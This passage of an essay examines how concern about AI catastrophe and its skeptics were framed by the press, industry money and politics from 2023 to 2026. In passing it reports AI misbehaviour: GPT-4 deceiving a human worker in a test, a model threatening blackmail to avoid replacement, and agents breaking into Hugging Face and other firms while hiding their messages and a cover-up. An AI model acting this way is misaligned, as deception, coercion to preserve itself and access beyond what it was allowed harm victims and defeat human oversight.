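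Tone is also a poor measure of standing. "AI could kill everyone, leading scientist warns" is a very negative headline that treats the scientist with respect, while "Ignore the AI doomsayers" might also score as negative but treats the people it describes as not worth hearing. A study of how the press treated the two camps would have to code whether each article presented a speaker as credible. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study that came a little closer by looking at how people appeared in the coverage. Between June 2020 and September 2023, journalists at three newspapers from the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil often described AI's arrival as unavoidable and its course as a power struggle among governments, companies, experts and citizens. Readers of such a story may care more about who is winning than about whose forecast is better.

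### Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

Even before ChatGPT, some experts on stories about AI thought that talk of catastrophe distracted people from present harms. A humanities scholar interviewed in 2022 for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said Bostrom and Tegmark had filled their books with "wonderful stories". The scholar said these stories made superintelligence easy to talk about but did not make it the greatest risk.

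Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested how headlines about AI affect readers in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that they would differ in subject but not in style.

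Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, or how much they would matter. If talk of extinction distracts people from immediate harms, participants who had read about extinction should have rated those harms lower.

| Effect of the extinction headlines on ratings of | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe (scale of 1–5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
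| AI's capability to cause immediate harms (1–5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12, not significant |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1–10) | – | +0.36, not significant | +0.07, not significant |
| Impact of immediate harms (1–10) | – | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, not significant |

The significance results in the table are corrected for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and if all of them had been false, about three would still have passed the usual 5 percent test by chance. The only sign of distraction, the fall of 0.42 points in May, just missed significance after the correction and didn't recur in a larger sample in June. The headlines did make people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, but only by about a quarter of a point.

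People were more worried about immediate harms than about catastrophe, whatever they had read. They rated these harms as more likely, and AI as more capable of causing them, but they rated the impact of the two about the same. Few people can really believe that human extinction matters no more than biased software, so the ten-point scale may not have let them show how much worse extinction would be.

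These are good experiments, and they make it hard to argue that readers who hear about extinction stop caring about discrimination. But the distraction argument is also about institutions. A minister with one bill to pass has to choose among dangers, even if a survey respondent can rate them all 9 out of 10. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, notes that the experiments don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

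The evidence on policy is more limited but agrees with the experiments. Swoboda and colleagues cite Erich Grunewald's 2023 finding that policymakers and the public did not begin to ignore present harms as concern about extinction grew, and that attention to some of those harms even increased. This is evidence against a large distraction effect, though present harms might have received still more attention if nobody had been talking about extinction.

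Some people who want the public to act on AI risk propose appealing to the same preference for immediate concerns. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have not produced sustained public pressure. They tested messages on 1,063 people and recommend talking about jobs, relationships and mental health instead. They blame the failure of extinction messages on psychological barriers, including reluctance to think about death and difficulty imagining exponential growth. A simpler explanation is that many people find extinction unlikely, as participants in the Hoes and Gilardi experiments did.

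The university announced the experiments under the headline *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, although the paper's title was about how talk of existential risk does not distract people from current harms. On social media, Hoes wrote that people consistently prioritize current threats over "sci-fi doom". In *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a blogger worried about AI risk called the phrase "beyond obnoxious" but accepted the result, which contradicted the common accusation that people like him draw attention away from current threats.

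### From "technopanic" to "doomer"

"Sci-fi doom" belongs to an old vocabulary. The epithets that Yampolskiy collected in 2021 mostly disparage the speaker's character or state of mind. "Technophobic" and "paranoid" suggest an illness, "crypto-religious" and "AI Apocalypsarians" suggest a sect, and "Terminator-like fantasies" suggests that the speaker got the idea from films. "Technopanic" suggests mass panic, and "Luddite", the name of ITIF's award, suggests hostility to machines. The mildest of these words, "alarmism", may do the most damage, because a newspaper can print it without seeming rude. It means raising an alarm without good reason, so anyone who uses it is already assuming that the alarm is false.

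Respectable publications were using similar language in 2023. An editorial in *Nature* that year, quoted in the reply *Big bang, low bar*, contrasted "fearmongering narratives" about existential risks with "serious discussion about actual risks". By writing "actual", the editors assumed that existential risks were not real, which was the point they needed to argue. A week later *The Washington Post* quoted critics who thought that claims about AI catastrophe "sound closer to a religion than research". Academic titles could be mocking too. *Sci-Fi-Pilled Male Myth-Making*, Horvathova's 2024 master's dissertation at the London School of Economics, examined how British news portrayed AI as an existential threat and whose voices were missing from the coverage.

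"Doomer" came from outside the AI debate. In the 2010s it was a name for people online who had despaired over problems such as peak oil, overpopulation and climate change. Many thought that disaster was coming and that nothing would stop it. The label is a poor fit for most people worried about AI, since they sign petitions, do safety research and lobby governments in the hope of preventing a catastrophe. A critic who calls them doomers implies that they have given up hope, which few of them say they have, and makes their proposals sound pointless.

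People who discussed AI risk had supplied part of the word "doomer" themselves. Since at least 2009, they had used "p(doom)", half as a joke, as shorthand for the probability of catastrophe. The term became widely known in 2023, and once researchers were quoting their own p(doom), "doomer" was an obvious name for anyone whose number was high. Researchers might give a p(doom) of 10 percent to express deep uncertainty. But after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reported that people outside the laboratories increasingly heard such figures "as a safety alarm".

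Worried people have labels for their opponents too. Yampolskiy says he first used "AI risk denier" in a 2015 paper. His definition of denial covers unwarranted doubt about the danger, but also accepting the danger and failing to act on it, so a great many worried people would count as deniers. He concedes that "skepticism" is a fair word for doubts about future superintelligence, because the evidence is weaker and nobody can test a machine that doesn't exist. "Denier" also recalls people who reject the evidence for climate change, and there is no comparable evidence for AI catastrophe. "Accelerationist", for someone who wants AI developed faster, is less insulting, and some people proudly call themselves that. But it doesn't accurately describe skeptics in general, since a person can doubt AI risk and still want strict rules on facial recognition.

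This evidence shows that prominent people used the labels, but not that the labels made readers take the people described less seriously. The content studies count topics, sources and tone, and don't measure readers' opinions of those people. Hoes and Gilardi measured 19 outcomes across their experiments, including feelings toward AI, support for regulation and willingness to sign a petition, but not the credibility of anyone giving a warning. Researchers could easily test the labels by giving two groups the same article, with the scientist called a "researcher" in one version and a "doomer" in the other. The "doomer" label might well make the scientist seem less competent, or readers might take it mainly as a sign of whose side the journalist was on and trust the journalist less.

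## Judging a warning by the motives of the person who gives it

Critics can dismiss a warning by calling the person who gives it a "doomer", which implies that they are too gloomy, or by pointing out that they stand to gain from it. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI said that their most advanced models were dangerous and needed regulation and independent testing. In ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), Garance Burke of the Associated Press asked what they had to gain. It was a fair question, because both companies were hoping to sell shares to the public.

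The answer affects how much a warning is worth as evidence. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a danger is real, and then hears someone warn about it. How far the listener's estimate should move depends on how likely that speaker was to give the warning in either case:

| Speaker | Chance of warning if the danger is real | Chance of warning if it isn't | Listener's new estimate |
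|---|---|---|---|
| Has no stake | 80 percent | 20 percent | 31 percent |
| Gains by warning | 90 percent | 60 percent | 14 percent |
| Would warn regardless | 100 percent | 100 percent | 10 percent |
| Loses a lot by warning | 40 percent | 5 percent | 47 percent |

The figures are invented, but the pattern is the same with other figures. A warning from someone who would have given it whether or not the danger was real is not evidence either way, so the listener's estimate stays at 10 percent. People who say "of course they'd say that" often treat the warning as evidence that the danger isn't real, which would make sense only if the speaker were more likely to warn when there was no danger. The calculation applies only when listeners are taking the speaker's word. If a company head explains why an AI system would resist being switched off, listeners can check the reasoning, and the speaker's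 shares in the company don't make it any better or worse.

Seeing through a sales pitch also makes the listener look shrewd. The psychologists Olga Stavrova and Daniel Ehlebracht reported in 2018 that people tend to expect cynics to be cleverer than others. But in data from about 200,000 people in 30 countries, cynics generally did worse on tests of ability. The study was about general distrust of people, so it doesn't show whether any particular suspicion is right, but it suggests that a suspicious person can gain respect before anyone has checked the suspicion.

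In October 2026, the science writer Philip Ball published *We're all going to die, but not from AI* in Prospect. He described a BBC interview in which Geoffrey Hinton called a greater than 10 percent chance of extinction "not unreasonable", and the presenter could only say "Wow. Oh my god." Ball complained, fairly, that journalists had assumed the people who make AI must know best. But he also thought the real counterargument concerned the framing and not the probabilities. A reader who accepts that can feel shrewd for dismissing Hinton's estimate without asking whether it is too high.

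### Advertising power by advertising danger

Critics usually suspect AI companies of one of three motives, and the most familiar is hype. James O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities at University College Cork, makes this case in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (Noema, December 2025), observing that the loudest prophets of superintelligence are the people building it. Some estimates valued OpenAI at $500 billion, though AI companies had not yet shown they could consistently support themselves. O'Sullivan thinks investors stop asking ordinary questions about a business once they believe it is making humanity's last invention.

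Richard Seymour argues similarly in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that insiders who warn of extinction are presenting their own work as supremely important and worthy of huge investment. Serazio, a professor of communication, makes a more careful version of the argument in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026). He accepts that the risks may be real, but argues that a warning can also work as an advertisement, "intentional or not", because a machine that could end civilization could presumably also do routine tasks such as answering email.

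The critics have at least one good example. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it published a "system card", a document describing the model's tests and failures. In one test, which became famous, GPT-4 pretended to have poor eyesight to get a human worker to solve a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), the card left out the prompts and interventions of the people running the test, which made the model look more independent than it was. OpenAI had published the card voluntarily, and writers such as Yuval Noah Harari repeated the story.

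In 2025, Anthropic researchers put a model in a fictional company, where it threatened to expose an executive's affair to avoid being replaced. A member of Anthropic's alignment team, in a remark reposted by the programmer Willison (2026), said the point of the exercise was to have something "visceral" to describe to policymakers. That intent to persuade gives readers reason to ask how the researchers set up the test. But policymakers might regulate Anthropic, so frightening them would be an odd way to sell software.

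Serazio's own research also counts against the hype theory. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and empowerment. The companies decide what goes in these commercials, and they show AI organizing a book club or writing a child's fan letter. If danger sold the product, the ads would probably mention it. Investors may care more about how powerful AI is, but a company can tell them that AI will do most office work without adding that it might kill them. Jacobin's point that the warnings haven't hurt business shows only that customers and investors tolerate them.

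### Changing the subject

Some critics also suspect that companies talk about extinction to avoid talking about harms they already cause. The linguist Emily Bender told the BBC that companies are saying "look over here" to distract from environmental destruction and the exploitation of workers, as Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) reports. Sarah Shoker, who formerly led OpenAI's geopolitics team, made the same complaint to the Associated Press about military AI, which is already killing people.

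In the experiments on headlines, readers who heard about extinction didn't stop caring about present harms. But an executive testifying to Congress can still change the subject. *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray* (O'Shaughnessy, 2023) describes Sam Altman doing this in his 2023 testimony. Altman proposed licenses for future systems, said that they were "not for what these models are capable of today", and brushed off questions about privacy and copyright, both of which could have cost OpenAI a lot of money. This is the most concrete form of the distraction charge, though executives with no opinion about superintelligence also avoid questions about copyright.

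O'Shaughnessy's other example is the set of voluntary commitments that the White House negotiated with AI companies in 2023. They covered only models more powerful than the best then available, so they mostly left out the products that companies were already selling. He called these models "hypothetical", but companies released such models within about a year, which weakened his objection.

O'Sullivan thinks governments have put most of their political energy into speculative dangers, but his examples only partly support this. He concedes that President Biden's 2023 executive order mentioned civil rights, labor and discrimination, but objects that its strictest requirements applied to large models. He can say only that the European Union's AI Act has a section on such models, because much of the law deals with present uses.

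It is also hard to say which subject is the distraction. Burke's article lists uncontrolled hacking incidents, along with data centers and surveillance, among the things that companies would rather not discuss. But incidents such as the break-in at Hugging Face are some of the best evidence that developers might lose control of AI. A company that wanted the public to forget them would be unwise to start a debate about whether anyone can control AI.

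### Baptists and bootleggers

The suspicion with the most serious consequences for policy is of regulatory capture, in which an industry or its leading firms shape the rules for their own benefit. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made this argument in a June 2023 essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*, using an idea that the economist Bruce Yandle had published forty years earlier. Baptists supported bans on alcohol because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers profited from the bans by selling alcohol illegally. In Andreessen's version, the Baptists are people who sincerely fear AI. The bootleggers, who he thought usually win, are company heads who would make more money if the government licensed a few AI suppliers and kept out startups and free, openly available models.

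In October 2025, David Sacks, who was then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" after Jack Clark, one of its founders, published an essay about his fear of AI. Sacks also blamed the company for a rush of state laws that he said was hurting startups.

Capture is a real danger. O'Shaughnessy points out that if companies needed a license even to train an advanced system, small businesses and open-source developers would struggle to compete. Matthew Petti argues in Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) that fear of superintelligence is already making the industry more concentrated and less transparent. Some people worried about AI agree that capture is a danger. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in a comment on *AI Regulation is Unsafe* that supporters of regulation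 had hardly considered how capture might make catastrophe more likely.

Sacks's example is weaker than the general argument. Anthropic had supported a California safety law passed that September, but the law's heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. A firm trying to crush startups would have wanted those duties to apply to startups. Sacks could reply that fifty different state laws would burden startups anyway. That is a reasonable objection to state laws, and it doesn't depend on Anthropic having plotted against startups.

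People who repeat Andreessen's comparison often miss that the Baptists in it are sincere and might also be right about drink. If a licensing law would protect OpenAI from competitors, that is a good reason to vote against the law, because the protection adds to the precaution's downsides and may reduce the harm it averts. But the protection isn't evidence about how likely the catastrophe is.

### Alexander's three tests

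In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (October 2026), Scott Alexander called all three accusations "clearly false" and offered three tests.

He began with experts who have no AI company to promote. Most of the researchers in the latest AI Impacts survey were academics, and they were worried too. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are also worried. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them, says he isn't, but he runs a $3 billion AI company. Some people have also given up money to speak. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticize it, which could have cost him $2 million in shares. Jacob Coxon probably gave up millions when he left Anthropic in September 2026.

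A warning deserves extra weight when giving it hurts the speaker's own interests, so this is strong evidence that the companies did not invent the worry, but weaker evidence that they don't exaggerate it. Alexander says that company employees are no more likely to raise the alarm than outsiders, but gives no figures comparing them. Outsiders can also have interests. O'Sullivan notes that donors connected to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good by careful calculation, have spent a great deal on AI safety research, and that young researchers can see that the field offers money and prestige. Hinton, Kokotajlo and Coxon had also all worked for AI companies, and Ball suspects that the leaders of those companies have come to believe their own myth.

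Alexander then looked at what company leaders said before they had companies. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, took part in a long debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others about the danger of superintelligence in October 2013, when he didn't work in technology. In 2017, as an employee of OpenAI, he said in an interview that he feared an arms race between developers. He also hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of laboratories to prevent one. Hedley later told *The New Yorker* that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how the company would raise more money. There is less evidence of this kind for Altman. Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* quotes a 2015 blog post in which he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", but he helped found OpenAI the same year.

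Amodei almost certainly meant what he said in 2013, since Anthropic did not yet exist to profit from it. But a sincere belief can also last because it is profitable. Investors choose which founders to back, too. If talk of world-changing machines attracts investment, founders who really believe in them will raise more money than founders who don't, and sincere people will end up running the industry partly because their sincerity is good for business. Schneier and Sanders (2026) make a similar argument in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, where they say that people who feared unrestrained corporate AI founded OpenAI and Anthropic, and that market incentives then turned the companies into what their founders had feared.

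A sincere fear of AI can even become a reason to build it faster. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026) criticizes a plan that he attributes to Alexander himself, in which the more careful companies build very powerful AI first and use their lead to make it safe. Buterin compares this with an openly nationalistic plan to win the race and concludes that the two differ mainly in tone. If he is right, someone can give a sincere warning and still use it to justify what an ambitious company would want to do anyway.

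Alexander's remaining test is whether the supposed plots would make sense, and he thinks they would be "incredibly dumb". The warnings have caused the companies trouble. Trump dismissed talk of risks to humanity as a "HOAX" meant to help China, and Sacks now complains of a "Doomer Industrial Complex". OpenAI says it recently paused training of its most advanced models, which would be expensive if the aim were to advertise them.

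This test is the least reliable of the three, because it depends on guessing how warnings affect profits, and companies sometimes make foolish decisions. A warning can also hurt the industry while helping one firm in it. If customers think AI is dangerous, they may buy it from whichever firm seems most careful. Burke reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were using the alarm to present themselves as "cautious market leaders".

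Alexander's tests refute the claim that companies made up the danger, and they make it hard to defend Sacks's talk of a "strategy" or O'Sullivan's claim that the story does "very intentional political work". They are much weaker against Serazio, who thinks a warning can be honest and still help sales, and Andreessen, who thinks sincere people can help others profit.

### The tobacco comparison

People who profit from AI may also have reasons to play down its dangers. In 2018 the risk researcher Seth Baum compared the possible political uses of doubt about superintelligence with the "tobacco strategy". From the 1950s, cigarette companies promoted the idea that scientists hadn't settled whether smoking causes cancer, in order to delay government regulation. Fossil fuel and chemical companies later used the same method. All these companies were trying to persuade officials and the public, and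 could succeed without convincing many scientists.

Baum thought the strategy might work even better for AI. The people who build the technology also understand it best, as if tobacco agronomists had been in charge of studying cancer. Many AI researchers also had sincere doubts, left over from the AI winters, which a company could quote without paying for them. And nobody can run experiments on a superintelligent machine, because none exists.

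But Baum was describing something that might happen. In 2018 he found no skepticism about AI risk on the scale of that over tobacco or climate change. Skeptics were not running advertising campaigns, and they mostly were not attacking scholars who disagreed with them. The hints he found included academics protecting their field's reputation and unworried executives such as Mark Zuckerberg, though he admitted that one theory about Zuckerberg's motives might be conjecture. Only two of 45 projects to build AGI had dismissed the risks. Baum also foresaw that companies might instead express concern to look responsible, as polluters do when they advertise that they care about nature.

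The comparison to cigarette companies has the same weakness as the label "denier". Those companies kept denying a harm after studies of smokers had established it, but nobody has established that AI will cause a catastrophe.

Yampolskiy is less cautious. He calls the conflict of interest among AI developers "unquestionable" and compares them to the tobacco representatives who assured the public that cigarettes were safe. He quotes the novelist Upton Sinclair's remark that it is hard to get a man to understand something when his salary depends on not understanding it. He says AI researchers have reason to fear review boards, delays and outright bans. This may explain why some of them are too relaxed about the risk, but whether they are too relaxed is the question in dispute. Sinclair's remark applies equally to people whose salaries depend on the danger being real, and Yampolskiy has built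 much of his reputation on AI safety.

Yampolskiy expects people who profit from AI to deny the danger, while O'Sullivan expects them to proclaim it. Together, the two theories can explain anything an AI executive might say, so nobody can test either one just by listening to executives. Looking at what executives spend money on is more useful.

### What the industry has paid for

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counted more than $180 million in donations from AI companies, executives and investors to political groups ahead of the 2026 midterm elections. The center, which campaigns against big money in politics, compares this to spending by the cryptocurrency, oil and drug industries. The money went to more than one side. Anthropic, one of the donors, has funded Public First, a network that supports candidates who favor AI safeguards.

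The largest network, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with backers including Andreessen's firm and Brockman. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reported that such groups wanted to block state AI rules and punish lawmakers who push them. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) traced the spending for The Intercept, and Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarizes the findings. Leading the Future and Public First spent $50.7 million on the primaries. Of that, $21.3 million, or 42 percent, went to supporting or opposing one candidate, Alex Bores, who had written an AI regulation bill in New York and who lost his race. Leading the Future also routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, which a watchdog group alleges broke disclosure rules.

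This spending shows an interest in lighter or more uniform regulation, but not necessarily in doubt about AI risk, since somebody could fear AI and still prefer one federal law to fifty state ones. The donations are still evidence about the donors. Andreessen warned in 2023 about bootleggers who shape the rules for profit, and his firm now spends heavily to shape the rules for an industry it invests in. Brockman's company asks for regulation while he pays for a campaign against state regulators. The spending doesn't always get the result the donors want, either. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most Republicans backed by AI groups lost in November.

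The closest thing to the campaign Baum imagined came after Coxon resigned. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, collected more than 10,000 tweets from dozens of accounts and sorted them into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult" or linking AI safety to the "woke left". Each line of attack spiked right after the resignation. Many of the accounts had ties to Leading the Future, to Andreessen's firm or to the White House. Unlike most of the skeptics Baum described in 2018, these accounts attacked people's characters.

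Johnston runs a group that campaigns for stricter oversight of AI companies, and his method has limits. He searched for accounts promoting these attacks, so he can't say how much skepticism in general comes from the industry. Big news can set off a sudden burst of tweets without coordination. He also found heavy posting by people with no known industry ties, including some on the left who consider the fears corporate hype. His findings and the campaign records show an organized effort against regulation and against the people asking for it. No one has produced internal papers, like those that made the tobacco case so damning, showing that an AI company paid for public doubt about a catastrophe it privately expected.

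### What motives can show

Johnston observes that the accusation of running a paid influence campaign fits the accusers as well as their targets. A listener who discounted everyone with money at stake would rule out most of the company heads, many safety researchers and a good number of skeptics, and the danger would look about as large as before.

Motives are more useful for deciding what to check than for deciding whether a warning is true. A reader who suspected OpenAI of making GPT-4 look formidable had a reason to ask what the people running the test had done. They had given the model prompts that OpenAI left out of its account. Those prompts changed the story, and they would have mattered just as much if OpenAI had left them out by accident. Suspicion is most valuable when the public has only a company's word for the results of internal tests or for whether a safeguard works. Outside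 evaluators can help in these cases if the company lets them see enough.

Examining motives is much less useful against a published argument. Andreessen himself wrote in 2023 that impugning people's motives wasn't enough, and that one had to consider the arguments of Baptists and bootleggers on their merits. His own argument, like LeCun's, was that AI has no evolved urge to fight for survival. He has a large financial stake in AI being safe, but anyone who wants to know whether AI is safe still has to address the argument from instrumental convergence.

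## How concern about AI gained standing from 2023 to 2026

*Why Worry?*, a June 2023 editorial in the magazine *Asterisk*, describes how quickly AI risk became a respectable subject. When the editors began commissioning essays on it that January, they expected their biggest task to be convincing people outside "a small community of professional worriers" that the problem was serious. By June, they reported that their mothers were scared. Hinton and Bengio had also said publicly that they were worried, *The New Yorker* and the *Financial Times* had published essays about AI as a catastrophic threat, and the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had called AI an "existential risk".

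Concern about AI became more respectable between 2023 and 2026 as eminent people vouched for it, insiders gave something up to voice it, and incidents made it concrete. But it also lost ground in Washington during that period, and some audiences had already considered it respectable for years.

### Twenty-two words about extinction

In 2014 Brooks had described people worried about AI as "in tech but not AI". Critics could not dismiss Hinton and Bengio this way, because they had won computing's highest prize for the methods behind modern AI. LeCun had shared that prize and was not worried, so the winners were split two to one. Hinton and Bengio's concern showed that someone could understand AI thoroughly and still fear it, but it did not show that the fear was justified.

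On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a 22-word statement that begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and names pandemics and nuclear war as comparable risks. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, hundreds of AI researchers and industry leaders signed it, including Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The open letter of 2015 had not mentioned extinction.

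The statement gives no probability, date or policy, so people could sign it whether they thought the chance of extinction was 1 percent or nearly 100. As with the 2015 letter, a signature is weak evidence of how worried the signer was, though it does suggest that the signer no longer expected to look foolish. The list of names was also public, which gave worried researchers a little of the common knowledge that Yudkowsky thought only a fire alarm could create.

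The list included company heads, which invited accusations of hype, and the Asterisk editors noticed critics using words such as "hysteria" and "science fiction". But in November 2023 Britain hosted a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

### Money, books and meetings

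Concern about AI had brought rewards well before 2023. According to Transformer's spring 2026 essay *The AI safety movement needs normies*, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* reached the *New York Times* best-seller list and helped motivate the founding of OpenAI. Effective altruists steered a lot of money and talent into early safety research. For years, according to the essay, researchers, executives and the policymakers to whom they had direct access discussed the subject privately, and they often preferred this to talking to the public.

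*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, became another bestseller in 2025. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who thinks such books are wrong, guesses without citing a source that people he calls doomers have raised close to a billion dollars, and perhaps more. That would be about a hundred times the $10 million Musk gave in 2015.

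This is evidence against the complaint that worried people simply lost standing. A young researcher in 2022 could find a grant, a job and admiring colleagues in AI safety. But people can buy a book without respecting its author, and Marcus recalls that the *New York Times* reviewer compared the 2025 book to Scientology. Many of the donors were already worried, so their money is weak evidence of how anyone else saw the subject.

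Some insiders thought the private approach had hurt them. According to Transformer, the main complaints in a survey of 17 prominent safety experts in about 2024 were that their own community was insular and its arguments too theoretical. A former Biden official told *Politico* that Silicon Valley saw effective altruists as barely to the right of Elizabeth Warren, one of the most left-wing senators, while the left in Washington thought they were "the devil". Between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people protested against the AI race outside Anthropic's office in March 2026.

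### Where skeptics apologize

At some AI policy meetings, people felt they had to excuse their doubts about AGI. The artist and researcher Eryk Salvaggio, who doubts that AGI is coming, compared attending a conference on its dangers to sitting through a service of someone else's religion. In *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, Salvaggio (2025) writes that people who raise doubts about AGI in policy and legal discussions apologize for sounding like skeptics and insist that they aren't. He thinks the apology gives them credibility because it shows loyalty to the group. Others treat those who press the point as unhelpful rather than stupid, as if they were dragging politics into a conversation among safety engineers.

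Salvaggio describes the nervousness that Davison had joked about ten years earlier, but among doubters and in a different profession. Like Krueger, he was in the minority in the settings he describes, and he doesn't say how many people apologized or how often. He is also describing doubt that AGI is near, which is only one kind of AI risk skepticism.

Salvaggio believes that talk of existential risk has persuaded lawmakers and journalists much more than skepticism has, partly because decades of science fiction prepared them for it. If so, the same association with science fiction that embarrassed computer scientists helped persuade legislators.

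A Harvard audience shows how far a group's views on AI risk can differ from the profession's. About 180 people attended a talk on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on 11 March 2026. Soares summarized the book's case for 13 minutes, and Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35, raising counterarguments he had collected from colleagues. Before and after the event, the organizers asked the audience how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies went ahead largely unimpeded.

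Among the 89 people who answered both times, the average estimate was 50.5 percent before Soares spoke and 56.9 percent afterward. AI researchers in 2023 gave an average of 16.2 percent, on a question without the part about unimpeded companies. Most of the difference between the audience and the researchers therefore existed before he spoke. An estimate of 5 percent, typical among AI researchers, would have been unusual in this audience. Before the talk, 93 percent of the audience agreed with the 2023 extinction statement, compared with only about 40 percent of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 student survey.

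The discussion moved newcomers most. Of the 15 people who had known a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them, too few to mean much. Soares and Kestin wrote the study, so the speaker helped measure his own persuasiveness, and some of the audience may have given the answers they thought he wanted. But that can't explain the high estimates from before the talk. Those came from people who had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title and so already took its authors seriously.

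### What happened at Hugging Face

In late July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, but the public learned only part of what had happened. *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026) summarizes the 91-page report that METR's investigators produced at the end of August. According to the report, about 1,200 agents took part, and they set up hidden message boards where they left tens of thousands of messages about the break-in and how to cover it up.

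Anthropic then disclosed that its agents had hacked four companies, and Meta disclosed one such case. In September, OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had also got into a German wiki and RubyGems, a widely used library of code. The researchers who uncovered the RubyGems incident said the agents had uploaded about 2,000 malicious packages and tried to steal credentials, but OpenAI called the agents' actions "benign".

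The Hugging Face incident gave journalists a concrete case, with a victim, a date, a written record and an admission from the company responsible. In the newspaper articles that Chuan and colleagues studied, threats to human existence had been among the vaguest dangers. After the incident, readers no longer had to follow an argument about instrumental convergence to believe that AI agents could escape a developer's control and hide what they were doing. They could also believe this without believing that AI would cause human extinction, which made it easier to accept part of the concern.

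People still disagreed about what kind of event the break-in was. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on the METR report, wrote that it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Her figure is an impression, since nobody knows the full distance. The computer scientist Cal Newport compared the episode to sending a fleet of experimental self-driving cars onto the interstate in the hope that one would avoid crashing long enough to win a navigation contest. He saw it as negligence with ordinary technology and a sign of more "cyber mayhem" to come. Both accept that the break-in happened and was serious.

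The *New York Times* reported at the end of September that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is accurate, the incident was a miss, a harm that followed a dismissed warning. It would also mean that worried employees lacked influence at a company whose head had signed the extinction statement.

### Coxon's resignation

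Open Magazine's *‘AI could kill us all’* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, 27, resigned from Anthropic in early September. He had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. In posts on X, he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing toward superintelligence that could improve itself. He wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He added that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press to "sound sensible", but that he had heard the same people express fear.

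If Coxon's last claim is right, people at the top of the industry had been hiding their worry to protect their reputations, and the public had wrongly assumed they were calm. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, soon replied that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above 10 percent. His post drew more than 37 million views.

The money Coxon probably gave up is good evidence that he meant what he said, but it doesn't explain why so many people listened. Kokotajlo had also put money at risk, in 2024, but he reached a much smaller audience. In 2022 Google fired Blake Lemoine, an engineer who had said one of its language models was sentient, but losing his job did not make many people believe him.

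Garfinkle (2026), in *The AI apocalypse warning that finally went mainstream*, was reminded of Lemoine and asked what had changed. She quotes her colleague Emily Forlini, who thought the Hugging Face incident had shown people what a rogue AI might do, and that worries about jobs and data centers had made them more willing to listen. The timing probably mattered more than the size of Coxon's sacrifice. He also began touring the news networks the day he posted, and the singer Sheryl Crow urged her followers to take him seriously.

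The following weekend Amodei published a 3,800-word essay calling for slower development. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one at Hugging Face might be able to take over the entire internet. Altman agreed that slowing down would be worth the downsides. Two more researchers, one from Anthropic and one from Google DeepMind, announced that they were leaving for METR.

### "Far too weird"

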